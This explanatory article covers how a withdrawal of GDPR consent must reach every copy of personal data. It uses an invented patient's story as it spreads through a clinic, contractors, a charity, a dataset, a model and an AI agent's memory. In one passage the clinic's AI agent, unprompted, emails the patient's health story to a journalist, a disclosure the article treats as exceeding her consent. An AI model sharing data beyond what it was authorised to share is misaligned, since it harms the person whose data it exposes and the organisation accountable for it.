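# Making a withdrawal of consent reach every copy of personal data held by automated systems

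## What happens to shared data, and what withdrawing consent means

A person withdraws consent when they end a permission they gave earlier for the use of their personal data. In the European Union, anyone can do this at any time, and it must be as easy as giving the permission was. The person normally tells one organisation. By then, that organisation may have passed the data to contractors and partners, strangers may have copied it from the web, and software may have turned it into summaries, search indexes and trained models. Each copy remains until somebody deletes it, and those who can delete it may never hear that the permission has ended.

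Mira, an invented patient, agrees to let her clinic publish her photo and the story of her treatment. Later she changes her mind and writes to the clinic.

### Who holds the data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, through a location, a number or some combination of physical and social details. If a neighbour could recognise Mira from her illness and her town, the law still covers her story after her name is removed. The story is also health data, which organisations may process only under a listed exception. The clinic relied on the exception for explicit consent.

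Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with data, including storing and erasing it. A clinic that only keeps Mira's photo on a disk is therefore still processing it, and needs a legal basis to do so. A legal basis is one of the grounds the law permits for processing, and consent is only one of them.

A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, in this case the clinic. A processor is a contractor that handles personal data on a controller's instructions, such as the company that mails out the clinic's newsletter. A recipient is anyone to whom the data has been disclosed, whether controller or processor. A company's role depends on the particular use of data. The mailing company is a processor when it sends the clinic's newsletter and a controller when it runs its own payroll. It would also be a controller if it put Mira's photo in its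 own advertising.

The last term, derived copy, means anything made from the original data that still contains information about the person. The GDPR does not use this term.

### Mira's eight copies

The clinic saved the photo and story in its database, and a nightly job copied the database to a back-up. Staff uploaded both items to the mailing contractor and sent them to a partner charity, which put them on its website. The clinic runs an AI agent, a system that uses an AI model and tools such as email, databases and web browsers to carry out tasks. The agent read Mira's entry in the database and kept notes on it in its memory. When a journalist wrote in looking for patients to feature, the agent replied with Mira's story. A web crawler copied the charity's page into a public dataset, and a developer trained a model on that dataset.

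| | Copy | Who holds it | Does the clinic know of it? | Verbatim or derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry in the clinic's database | The clinic | Yes | Verbatim |
| 2 | Back-up of the database | The clinic | Yes | Verbatim |
| 3 | Upload in the mailing contractor's system | The contractor, as processor | Yes | Verbatim |
| 4 | Page on the partner charity's website | The charity, as a separate controller | Yes | Verbatim |
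| 5 | Summary and embedding in the agent's memory | The clinic | It knows of the agent, probably not of these notes | Derived |
| 6 | Email to a journalist | The journalist | Only if someone reads the agent's sent mail | Photo verbatim, story retold by the agent |
| 7 | Entry in a scraped public dataset | The compiler, and anyone who downloaded it | No | Verbatim |
| 8 | Model trained on the dataset | The developer, and anyone running the model | No | Derived |

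Deleting the first copy doesn't delete the others. The data passed from the clinic's database to the charity, then into the dataset, and then into the model, and the clinic saw only the first of these steps. The agent's notes and the email came from the clinic's own system, so the clinic can find out about them, but no employee chose to create either one.

Verbatim copies are comparatively easy to recognise, because a search for Mira's name or for the exact image file will turn them up. Derived copies come in several kinds, and that search misses each kind for a different reason.

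The most familiar kind is rewritten text, such as summaries, translations, extracted facts and an agent's notes to itself. A person can read it, but it may leave out the name and keep everything else. It may also contain things Mira never wrote. An agent that files her under "willing to talk to the press" has created new personal data that appears nowhere in the original.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image and is used for search. A model converts each stored item into an embedding, giving items with similar meanings similar numbers. When a user types a query, the system converts that too and fetches the items whose embeddings are closest. Nobody can read Mira's story by looking at its embedding, but a search can still use the embedding to find her. Embeddings are stored in a separate index, so hers can remain after the original text is deleted.

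A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the software repeatedly compares the model's output with an example and shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. Mira's page shifts many weights very slightly, and later examples shift the same ones again, so the model has no separate record of her page that anyone could delete. The finished model may not hold any information about her. It might reproduce whole sentences of her story, or nothing that anyone could trace to her, in which case it would not be a derived copy of her data. Similarly, a line in the clinic's annual report giving the number of patient stories it published is not a derived copy, because it contains no information about her even though her story was counted.

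### Four acts that people confuse

Mira could do four different things, and they do not have the same effect.

| Act | Past use | Future use | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent | Stays lawful | Must stop, unless another legal basis covers it | The controller must erase them if no other legal basis remains |
| Requesting erasure | No change | Ends along with the data | The controller must erase them if a ground applies and no exception does |
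| Objecting to processing | No change | Must stop, unless the controller shows compelling grounds; direct marketing must always stop | The controller must erase them if the objection succeeds |
| Closing an account | No change | The service ends; other uses depend on the provider | Depends on the provider's terms and on the law |

The protection for past use covers only use that took place before consent was withdrawn. The clinic mailed newsletters with Mira's photo while it had her permission, so those mailings remain lawful. The charity's web page is different, because keeping it online after the withdrawal is a continuing use of the old data.

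The GDPR preserves the lawfulness only of processing that took place before consent was withdrawn. Any later use of the old data, including storage, needs its own legal basis, and where none exists the controller must erase the data. On the GDPR's wording, that duty applies without a second letter from Mira asking for erasure. *Consent verification monitoring* (Robol, Breaux and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal system for checking whether a person's consent history permits a given use of data. It distinguishes a non-retroactive withdrawal, which blocks only data collected afterwards, from a retroactive one, which also blocks access to data already collected. It interprets the GDPR as letting an organisation choose the non-retroactive kind and keep using the data it has, which is hard to reconcile with the regulation's text.

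Robol and colleagues' distinction between blocking and deleting data is still useful, because an organisation that reports it has "removed" someone may have done either. In their system, data can stay in the database but be inaccessible after a retroactive withdrawal. A new consent can make these data accessible again, which is impossible once they have been erased.

Withdrawal also applies only to the purpose the person consented to. Mira agreed to publication, so her withdrawal ends only that. The clinic still keeps her medical record to treat her and, in many countries, because the law requires it.

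A request for erasure can succeed even if the data was never processed on the basis of consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists six grounds for erasure, including that the person has withdrawn consent, that the controller no longer needs the data, and that it processed the data unlawfully. There are also five exceptions: freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The journalist who received Mira's story might well rely on the exception for freedom of expression and information.

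Controllers struggle to erase even the copies they hold themselves. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that 32 authorities gathered answers from 764 controllers during 2025 and rated the overall level of compliance "average". Some controllers had no written procedure for erasure requests. Some misapplied the exceptions, had trouble with back-ups, or anonymised data poorly instead of deleting it. Compliance could be worse than this, because the authorities chose which controllers to approach and much of the evidence is self-reported. It is unlikely to be much better, since the right to erasure is also the most frequent topic in the authorities' final decisions on cross-border cases.

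The right to object applies to processing that does not rest on consent. The company that compiled the public dataset never asked for Mira's consent, so she has none to withdraw. It may instead rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that weighs an organisation's interests against the person's. If it does, she can object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company must then stop or show compelling reasons to continue. While it considers her objection, she can demand restriction, which lets the company store the data but do almost nothing else with them.

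Closing an account is a product feature that ends a customer's relationship with a service, and what happens to the data varies by provider. Mira has no account with the charity, the dataset's compiler or the model's developer, so for most copies of her data she has no account to close. Where accounts do exist, closing one is only one of several controls. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, lists account deletion separately from privacy requests, memory controls and the setting that governs the use of conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* distinguishes three other actions that users could easily confuse. Archiving a chat only hides it. Deleting a chat schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Disconnecting an outside app, such as an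 email account, stops ChatGPT from fetching new data from it but leaves in place the chats that already used the app's data.

### What automation changes

Organisations lost track of copies long before AI agents existed. But a clerk who sends a patient's story to a journalist has decided to send it, and may remember doing so. Automated systems make copies without a person deciding on each one. For example, OpenAI describes a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that synthesises many of a user's past conversations into the memory that ChatGPT uses later. The user does not approve each item added to that memory.

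Systems of this kind also rewrite what they keep. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that carry information from one session to the next. It warns that nothing in such an agent prevents a deleted record from surviving in a "derived tier", the material that the system built from the record. It also points out that condensing memories can destroy an exact identifier while leaving a usable summary. The survey treats this as a problem for an agent that later needs the identifier to do its job. For Mira, the problem is that a search of the agent's memory for her name would find nothing while a recognisable description of her remained. The surveyed works deal more with accumulating and retrieving information than with removing it, but this imbalance is only a rough indication because the collection is presented as a scoped map of the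 field, not a full census.

Data also leave the organisation through tools. OpenAI's "dots" are a current consumer example. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* covered the launch on 29 September 2026 and listed scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among the agents' tasks. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, begins with context from ChatGPT's memory, uses the apps its owner connects and keeps working between conversations. The owner chooses what it may do unprompted. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

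On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes among its everyday uses spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts. The dot would need the volunteers' names and availability, and perhaps to write to them. Because the volunteers gave those details to the organiser, a volunteer who later wants them deleted will write to the organiser, who may not know what the dot recorded or where it sent the information.

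Connected apps may also hold copies of a user's data. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that when ChatGPT uses an app, it may send the app relevant parts of the conversation, along with relevant memories where the settings permit. The app's provider then handles this data under its own terms. Disconnecting the app does not delete the user's chats, saved files or memory summary, and switching memory off does not disconnect the app. OpenAI advises users to review every source where the information appears. This is sensible advice for users who know what the sources are, but Mira's story reached an agent through somebody else's account, so she has no settings of her own to change.

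### The order of the work

Making a withdrawal reach all the copies takes five steps.

1. Decide who must act, and on which copies. The clinic's duties towards its own database differ from the charity's towards its website.
2. Find the copies, including those that no employee made.
3. Tell the other holders that the permission has ended.
4. Erase each copy by a method that suits it. What works on a database entry will not work on a model's weights.
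5. Check that the copies are gone and that nothing has restored them.

The order of the steps matters. A conscientious clinic might start by deleting Mira's database entry on the day her letter arrives. If that entry held the only record of who had received her story, the clinic could no longer trace it to the contractor and the charity.

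## Working out who must act after a withdrawal

Before the clinic deletes anything, it has to work out why it held each item, whether it may keep any, and which other holders it must instruct or inform. General rules in the GDPR settle most of these questions, but courts have tested only some of those rules.

### Whether the clinic must erase its own copies

A withdrawal under Article 7(3) of the GDPR applies only to processing based on consent, so the clinic first looks up the legal basis for each item. The published photo and story relied on Mira's consent, but her medical record did not.

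The clinic is in a worse position if it cannot find the form Mira signed, because a controller must be able to prove consent. Gibson Dunn's monthly digest of European privacy decisions (2026) describes a German company that sent advertising emails and could not produce the recipient's confirmation. In July 2026 the Düsseldorf Administrative Court upheld a reprimand against the company, holding that consent a controller cannot prove counts as never given. The company had an IP address and time stamps, but these do not show who was at the keyboard. Without the form, the clinic would have published Mira's photo unlawfully from the start, and unlawful processing is itself a ground for erasure under Article 17(1)(d).

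If the form turns up, Article 17(1)(b) requires erasure after the withdrawal only where no other legal ground covers the processing. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, the clinic cannot meet this condition by switching to its legitimate interests. An organisation has to choose a legal basis before it starts processing and tell the person what it is. If it changes the basis once the person withdraws, the choice it offered was never real. The other ground must therefore belong to a separate purpose that already existed, such as treating Mira. Health data also need one of the exceptions in Article 9, which do not include legitimate interests.

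The exceptions in Article 17(3) apply only as far as the processing is necessary for the named purpose, so they cover particular copies and uses, not a whole file. If Mira threatens to sue over the newsletter, the clinic may keep that issue and her consent form as evidence, but it may not keep mailing out her photo. A controller that refuses to erase data must also give specific reasons. Gibson Dunn report that in October 2026 the Danish authority accepted an employer's refusal to give documents to a former employee but criticised its explanation as too general. That case concerned access to data, but the duty to explain in Article 12(4) also covers refusals to erase.

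### Contractors

The clinic can require its mailing contractor to delete the upload by giving it a documented instruction under Article 28. Their contract must also oblige the contractor to help the clinic respond to people who exercise their rights. If the contractor uses a subcontractor, such as a cloud host, it must impose the same data protection obligations on the subcontractor, and it remains liable to the clinic if the subcontractor fails to meet them.

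The clinic remains responsible when it outsources. Several German authorities wrote to hotels about this in October 2026, after attackers had stolen guests' data from booking services. According to Gibson Dunn's summary of the letters, a hotel remains responsible for its guests' data even if an outside provider manages the bookings. If the contractor has used the data for its own purposes, an instruction from the clinic is no longer enough, because Article 28(10) makes the contractor a controller for that use.

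### The Proximus case

The partner charity is a controller, so the clinic cannot give it orders. But if the clinic erases data, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient, including the charity, unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort. The main authority on how far this duty extends is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022), case C-129/21.

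Proximus is a Belgian telecoms company that also publishes telephone directories. It receives subscribers' contact details from other operators, including Telenet, and passes details on to other directory publishers. On 13 January 2019 a Telenet customer asked Proximus to keep his details out of its directories and those of third parties. Proximus changed the code in his record to mark his details confidential. On 31 January Telenet sent a routine update that did not mark them confidential. Proximus's system processed the update automatically, and his number went back into the directories.

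He discovered this in August and complained to Proximus and to the Belgian data protection authority. Proximus removed the details again and asked Google to delete the links to them. Proximus told him that its monthly updates had informed the other publishers of his request, but that it knew nothing of their internal procedures. The authority fined Proximus €20,000 and ordered it to act on his withdrawal of consent, fix its procedures and stop passing the data on unlawfully. Proximus appealed, and the Brussels Court of Appeal referred four questions to the Court of Justice.

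Proximus argued that it had never needed consent, because Belgian law let it list subscribers until they opted out. The court held that publication in a directory requires consent. It also rejected the argument that the customer had only asked for a correction. His details were accurate and he wanted them taken down, so his request was for erasure. Mira's letter therefore counts as a request for erasure even if it only asks the clinic to stop publishing her story.

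The court then held that Proximus had to report the withdrawal both to the publishers that had received the details from it and to Telenet, which had supplied them. If Telenet was not told, the next update could undo the withdrawal, as had already happened once. Every controller that is told of a withdrawal must also tell the controllers it has supplied.

The court derived this from Article 19 read together with two general duties, to take measures that ensure compliance and to be able to demonstrate it. Read alone, Article 19 applies once a controller has erased something, but in Proximus the withdrawal itself triggers the duty. A clinic that lawfully keeps one copy for a lawsuit must therefore still tell the charity that the consent has ended.

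The customer had contacted only one company, and the court held that this was enough. Where several controllers rely on a single consent for the same purpose, the person can withdraw it by writing to any one of them. Otherwise, someone who had agreed once would have to track down every publisher, which would make withdrawing far harder than consenting. A publisher that relies on consent given to another company must also accept a withdrawal sent to another company. Mira could have written to the charity, and the charity would have had to tell the clinic.

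Article 17(2) covers search engines. A controller that has made data public and must erase them has to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. The available technology and the cost determine which steps are reasonable. The court held that an authority may order a directory publisher to inform search engines. This was easy in Belgium, where Google had 90% of desktop searches and 99% of searches on phones and tablets, so one message to Google covered nearly all searches. The judgment gives much less guidance on what a controller must do when many unknown crawlers have copied a page.

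It is also uncertain how much of Proximus applies outside telephone directories. The argument from ease of withdrawal applies generally because it comes from Article 7(3). But the court relied on special EU rules for directories when it found that one consent can cover publishers the customer had never heard of. In September 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the court without binding it, took a stricter view of marketing in case C-317/25 (the German law firm Beckmann und Norda reproduces the court's summary). The broadcaster Canal+ had advertising sent to about 3.9 million people whose internet providers had obtained their consent for unnamed "partners" to use their data. The Advocate General considered such consent valid only if people know who the partners are.

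If the court agrees, many chains of shared consent will have been unlawful from the start, and someone in Mira's position would have an additional ground for erasure. The charity might reply that the one-contact rule no longer applies because there was never a valid consent to share. That result would be perverse, and it would not help the charity much, because the charity would still be a recipient that the clinic has to inform.

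### The right to learn who received the data

Mira can check whether the clinic has told every recipient only if she knows who the recipients are. In *RW v Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), a man asked the Austrian postal company who had received his data. The company named only categories, such as advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. The Court of Justice held that a person who asks is entitled to know who the recipients are. The controller may give categories instead only if it cannot identify the recipients or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If the person asks, Article 19 separately requires the controller to name the recipients it has to inform.

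The clinic therefore has to name the contractor, the charity and the journalist, not just say that it shared her story with "partners and media". It can name the journalist only if somebody looks through the agent's sent mail.

### When informing a recipient is too much to ask

The GDPR doesn't define "impossible" or "disproportionate effort". Impossibility is simpler, because the clinic cannot inform a person it cannot identify or reach. Deciding whether effort is disproportionate requires weighing it against something, and the regulation doesn't specify what.

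The case for a strict reading starts from the controller's duty to demonstrate compliance. The clinic chose to disclose the data, so it should have to show why it cannot trace it. A generous exception would also give the best excuse to a clinic that logged nothing. And Mira would have to find for herself every recipient that the clinic doesn't tell, which is the burden the court in Proximus wanted to spare people.

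There are also good arguments for a lenient reading. The legislators wrote the exception into the text, so they accepted that some recipients would never be told. Tracing old recipients may require the clinic to keep more personal data for longer, including logs of every recipient. Notices can also do harm. If the newsletter went to 5,000 subscribers, each of them is arguably a recipient, and a message to all of them would cost the clinic almost nothing. But it would remind 5,000 people of Mira's illness and tell them that she regrets speaking about it, when most could do little except delete an old email.

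The strict reading seems right for any organisation whose address the clinic has, because sending a message takes minutes and Mira's health data are sensitive. The newsletter case shows that effort cannot be the only consideration, and that a sensible controller would ask Mira before writing to thousands of readers.

California's privacy regulations define disproportionate effort in a way that would improve the European rule. Effort is disproportionate if it significantly outweighs the effect that not responding would foreseeably have on the consumer, and a business that never set up adequate procedures for handling requests cannot claim it. That exclusion directly addresses the problem of bad records. A European authority could reach a similar result through the accountability duty, but would have to argue for it case by case.

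### What a notified recipient may keep

A recipient that learns of the withdrawal must make the same decisions itself. If it relied on Mira's consent, it must stop and erase. If it has its own legal basis, it may keep what that basis requires. The charity may need to keep its correspondence with the clinic in case somebody later disputes that it had permission to publish. Tax law may require it to keep the invoice from the page's designer. It doesn't need to keep Mira's photo online for either purpose.

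The exception for freedom of expression gives the journalist the strongest claim to keep everything. How far it protects the journalist varies by country, because Article 85 requires member states to write their own exemptions for journalism. The clinic must still inform the journalist, since the exemption covers the journalist's work and not the clinic's duty to inform.

The agent's email probably led the journalist to think Mira was willing to appear in the press. A journalist who learns otherwise from the notice before publication may well drop her from the article, even if the law allows them to include her. It would then also be harder to argue that keeping her photo is necessary for journalism.

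### When an AI agent passed the data on

No employee sent that email, which raises the question of who is legally responsible for it. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addressed this in a January 2026 report on AI agents. The chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* states that agents are not legal entities and that the organisation is responsible even if it tries to blame the agent. Controllers and processors still have their usual duties.

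The role of controller depends on making decisions about purposes and means. The clinic made such a decision, even if it was a careless one, when it gave its agent access to patient stories and outgoing mail and told it to deal with correspondence. This is so even though nobody at the clinic decided to offer Mira's story to the press. The ICO accepts that organisations do not fully control what their agents do, but says they still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate. They can often also decide which information it may read and which actions need a person's approval.

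The clinic is in a harder position with an agent than with an employee. An employee who copies patient files for private purposes can become a controller in their own right and take on some of the blame. An agent cannot be a controller, so responsibility cannot pass to anyone else inside the clinic.

The company that supplies the agent may share the duty to act. If it runs the software only on the clinic's instructions, it is a processor and must delete on request. If it uses the agent's conversations to improve its own models, it is a controller for that use, and Mira has direct rights against it.

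Responsibility also covers tools that management never approved. The ICO warns in its chapter that employees who experiment with agents may quickly process personal data in ways nobody anticipated, and that some agents exist only for a single task. Gibson Dunn reports that in October 2026 the ICO announced a reprimand and an enforcement notice against London's Metropolitan Police, whose officers and staff had registered around 500 free accounts on an outside crime-reporting platform and shared personal data there. The case involved people rather than agents, but the ICO faulted the force for having no proper process for approving such tools. A clinic whose receptionist connects a personal agent to the patient database could expect similar treatment.

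The clinic also has to ask whether Mira's consent ever covered the email. She agreed that the clinic could publish her story, and consent to the use of health data must be explicit and specific. Sending the story to a journalist, who would decide what to do with it, is arguably a different purpose. If so, the disclosure was unlawful when the agent made it. It may also count as a personal data breach, which the clinic must report to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put her at risk.

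The ICO acknowledges that agents' complicated data flows make it harder to remove information when a person withdraws consent. It treats this as a reason to design systems with people's data rights in mind before deploying them, not as an excuse for failing to act. The law leaves a gap where private individuals hold the data, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. A neighbour whose own agent has stored Mira's story may therefore owe her nothing, although the company that provides the agent can still have duties.

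### How quickly they must act

Article 12(3) gives a controller one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and two more if the request is complex or there are many requests. This is the deadline for the reply, though organisations easily mistake it for the time allowed to do the work. The controller must erase the data "without undue delay", and the clinic may not keep publishing the photo during that month, because the consent has already ended.

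Article 19 sets no deadline for informing recipients, but the dates in Proximus suggest how much time a controller has. Telenet's update arrived 18 days after the customer's request, so if Proximus had waited until the thirtieth day to write to Telenet, the number would already have been back in the directories. Where a supplier sends updates automatically, the notice has to arrive before the next update.

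### Where EU law may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own, and negotiations among the institutions begin only once it does (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament. The changes were still only planned on 17 November, according to Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The clinic therefore applies the existing GDPR in early December 2026.

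Several of the Council's changes would matter to a person withdrawing consent. Gibson Dunn describe a new provision under which pseudonymised data (data with identifying details replaced by codes) are not personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people concerned. Such a recipient might then have no personal data to erase when notified of a withdrawal. The Council would also simplify the rules on unfounded or excessive requests. If the final wording makes refusals easier, fewer people will learn who received their data, because the *Österreichische Post* ruling has an exception for those requests. A third change would let organisations process sensitive data for AI systems under certain safeguards, which could give a model's developer a basis it may lack today for holding health data.

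A separate question is whether a person can stop further disclosure without having the data erased. It arises in case C-40/25, described in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Oberlandesgericht Wien (Austria)* (2025). A person wanted a court to forbid CRIF, a credit reference agency, from unlawfully passing on their data. They wanted to stay in its database because companies that search it may refuse to deal with somebody they cannot find.

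As of December 2026, there is no sign of a ruling or an Advocate General's opinion in C-40/25, but the Court of Justice largely answered the question in *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23, September 2025). According to *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a review of the year's judgments by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the GDPR itself gives no right to an injunction against future unlawful processing if the person has not asked for erasure, but national law may provide one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied that approach in July 2026, ruling that courts may not dismiss such a claim on the ground that the GDPR leaves no room for national law (Albrecht, *BGH*, 2026). A patient who wants her clinic to keep her story in its archive but never send it out again therefore depends on her own country's law for an injunction.

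### California and India

| | GDPR | California Consumer Privacy Act | India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the use | Withdrawal of consent, or another ground for erasure | A request to delete | Withdrawal of consent, or a request for erasure |
| Which data | All personal data concerning the person | Data the business collected from the person | Digital data processed with consent |
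| Contractors | Controller instructs them | Business tells them to delete | Organisation must make them erase |
| Other recipients | Controller informs each one | Business informs those to whom it sold or shared the data | No duty to inform them |
| Time limit | Without undue delay; reply within one month | 45 days, extendable once to 90 | Use must stop within a reasonable time |

California's right is narrower than it appears in the table. It applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it normally wouldn't cover a charity like the one in Mira's case, and separate laws cover medical records. The state also runs a platform that sends deletion requests to data brokers.

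The Indian Act links withdrawal to erasure as directly as the GDPR does, and it lets people ask which organisations received their data. People then have to write to each organisation themselves, which is what the Court of Justice wanted to avoid in Proximus. Most of these duties begin only in May 2027, under the timetable the Indian government set in November 2025. Neither law requires an organisation to inform whoever supplied the data, so a supplier like Telenet could keep restoring the data.

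### The decisions for Mira's eight copies

| | Copy | Who must act | What the holder may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database entry | The clinic erases it | The medical record, and proof of past consent |
| 2 | Back-up | The clinic erases it | The same as for the database |
| 3 | Contractor's upload | The clinic instructs, the contractor deletes | Only what a law requires |
| 4 | Charity's web page | The clinic informs the charity, which removes the page and informs search engines | Evidence that it had permission |
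| 5 | Agent's memory | The clinic erases it | Nothing that served only publication |
| 6 | Email to the journalist | The clinic erases the sent copy and informs the journalist | Possibly everything, under national rules on journalism |
| 7 | Public dataset | The charity takes reasonable steps to inform the compiler, which must decide for itself | Depends on the compiler's own legal basis |
| 8 | Trained model | The developer, if the model contains her data | Depends on the developer's own legal basis |

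The clinic is directly responsible for the copies in the agent's notes and in back-ups, as well as the database entry. The notes are also the clinic's own processing, and the GDPR has no exception for back-ups, however hard they are to edit.

For the dataset, the duty under Article 17(2) falls most clearly on the charity, because it put the page online. An authority might well hold that the clinic also made the data public by supplying the story for publication, so the safe course is for both to act.

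Since the compiler and the developer never relied on Mira's consent, she has to object, or argue that they had no right to the data in the first place. The second argument is good for health data, because a legitimate interest is not enough without an exception under Article 9. The compiler might answer that Mira made the story public herself, which is one of those exceptions. But the clinic and the charity published it, and she has since withdrawn her permission.

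## Finding the copies with data lineage

The clinic can apply those rules only to copies it knows about. When Mira's letter arrives, the clinic has a database entry, and two or three employees remember sending her story to the charity. Nobody has checked the memory of the clinic's AI agent.

The clinic should also have a record of processing activities. Article 30 of the GDPR requires controllers to write down their purposes, the categories of people and data involved, the categories of recipients and, where possible, the planned time limits for erasure. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are partly exempt, but not for health data. The clinic's record might contain the line "patient stories, with consent, shared with communications contractors and partner organisations". Staff could use that line to work out which departments to ring, but not to establish whether Mira's own story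 went to the charity. The record also covers only the processing that somebody thought to write down, so it probably omits the agent's memory.

Regulators rarely catch the copies that such a record leaves out. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) classifies 205 enforcement decisions on erasure from the GDPR's first five years. In 54 cases the organisation never answered the request, while only five cases concerned a failure to pass a deletion on to every system. In one of those five, Rebtel Networks kept sending marketing emails to an address after granting a request to erase it. The number is probably low because people notice when their request goes unanswered but cannot see a copy left in a second database until somebody uses it.

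### Tables, columns and single records

Data lineage is a record of where each piece of data came from and what was made from it. Organisations keep it at different levels of detail. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) defines two levels for database queries. Table-level lineage lists the input tables that contribute to an output. Column-level lineage links each output column to every input column whose values could affect it. Record-level lineage is more detailed and follows individual rows.

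Suppose the clinic exports stories for its website. Table-level lineage shows that the export draws on the table of patient stories, and column-level lineage shows that its images come from the photo column. Only record-level lineage shows that row 212 is Mira's.

The column-level definition includes columns that a query reads but doesn't copy. For example, if the clinic makes a mailing list by selecting patients with one diagnosis, the list may contain only names and addresses, yet anyone who knows how the clinic made it also knows what illness those patients have. Software that followed only copied values would miss the link between the list and the diagnosis column. But the broad definition also produces long lists of columns that might be affected by a change. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an online shop plans to edit one column of its web records. The edit directly changes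 one column in the next table, but because later queries compare and join the affected data, every column in two further tables might also change.

Record-level lineage usually requires a modified database engine or software that rewrites each query, and few organisations will pay for that everywhere. A cheaper method is to use table-level lineage to find the tables that could contain Mira's data, then search those tables for her patient number. This works as long as the copy still has the number.

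### The closure of Mira's photo

A lineage graph represents each copy as a point, with an arrow from one copy to another if somebody or some program made the second from the first. The lineage closure of an item *x* is *x* together with everything that can be reached by following the arrows. If *y₁* to *yₙ* are the items made directly from *x*, then

C(*x*) = {*x*} ∪ C(*y₁*) ∪ … ∪ C(*yₙ*).

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, uses a definition of the same form for messages in a chat history.

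The clinic computes the closure by keeping a list of the copies it has found and following the arrows out of each one. The numbers below refer to Mira's eight copies, and the search starts from the photo in the database entry.

| Round | Arrows followed | Copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1, database entry |
| 1 | 1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 1→5, 1→6 | 2, back-up; 3, contractor's upload; 4, charity's page; 5, agent's memory; 6, email to the journalist |
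| 2 | 4→7, 5→6 | 7, public dataset (the email is already on the list) |
| 3 | 7→8 | 8, trained model |
| 4 | None left | None, so the search stops |

Two arrows lead to the email because the agent attached the photo from the database and wrote the text from its own notes. The arrow from the database to those notes shows only that the agent read the whole entry. The notes may contain nothing from the photo, but the clinic has to look at them to find out.

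The closure is therefore a list of things to inspect, and the clinic should not delete everything on it automatically. The annual report that counts patient stories is in the closure of Mira's entry but is not a derived copy. A newsletter issue featuring her may also feature nine other patients. Salgado, Denker and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Smart Data Processing and Storage Model*, warn that destroying everything that depends on a revoked item could be catastrophic, and consider rebuilding the dependent items without it. They had not yet built revocation into their prototype. If the graph has no loops, software can sort the items so that each comes after its sources, and rebuild each of them once. If two databases update each other, rebuilding one can trigger a rebuild of the other, endlessly. Searching a graph with loops is easier than rebuilding its items, because the search can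 skip anything already on its list.

### How organisations capture lineage

Searching the lineage graph is simple once its arrows exist, but getting them takes more work. There are three main ways to do it: engineers declare the arrows, software extracts them from queries and code, or systems record them at run time.

Facebook used declaration on a large scale. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework in which developers who link two kinds of data must specify what happens to one when a user deletes the other. The link from a photo's entry to its image file is "deep", so deleting the entry also deletes the file. The link from the photo to the user who posted it is "shallow", so deleting the photo removes the link but not the user's account. A third setting deletes an item only when the last link to it has been removed.

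Developers seldom handled deletion unless the DELF framework required it. Between April and July 2019, Instagram's developers created 70 new kinds of link that were temporarily exempt from having to declare how deletion should work, and they handled deletion for only 14. Where DELF required a declaration, an expert who reviewed four days of changes judged 97.6% of the declarations correct. At Facebook's pace of development, that still meant about two incorrect declarations a day. Automated checks could classify roughly three-quarters of the link types and were right 95% of the time.

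A wrong link can also cause a system to delete too much. In July 2018, before DELF handled such cases, Facebook discovered a bug that deleted shared videos whenever a temporary item pointing to them expired. The bug had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. More than ten engineering teams spent 70 days restoring videos but could not recover all of them.

DELF has no record of links that developers don't declare. This happens, for example, when a developer stores a user's ID as an ordinary number. Facebook therefore scans samples of its data for IDs that point to deleted items.

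Reading lineage from existing queries and code takes less work, because nobody has to declare anything or run the queries. But code can be ambiguous. If a query selects "all columns" of a table without naming them, a tool with no description of that table cannot determine which columns were copied. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by first processing the queries that define the missing tables. Other details can be known only when a program runs. *OneProvenance* (Psallidas, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a database program that fills a sales history by one of two routes, depending on a version number. The code shows both routes but not which one ran. Code also contains no record of an employee attaching a file to an email by hand, which may be how Mira's story reached the charity.

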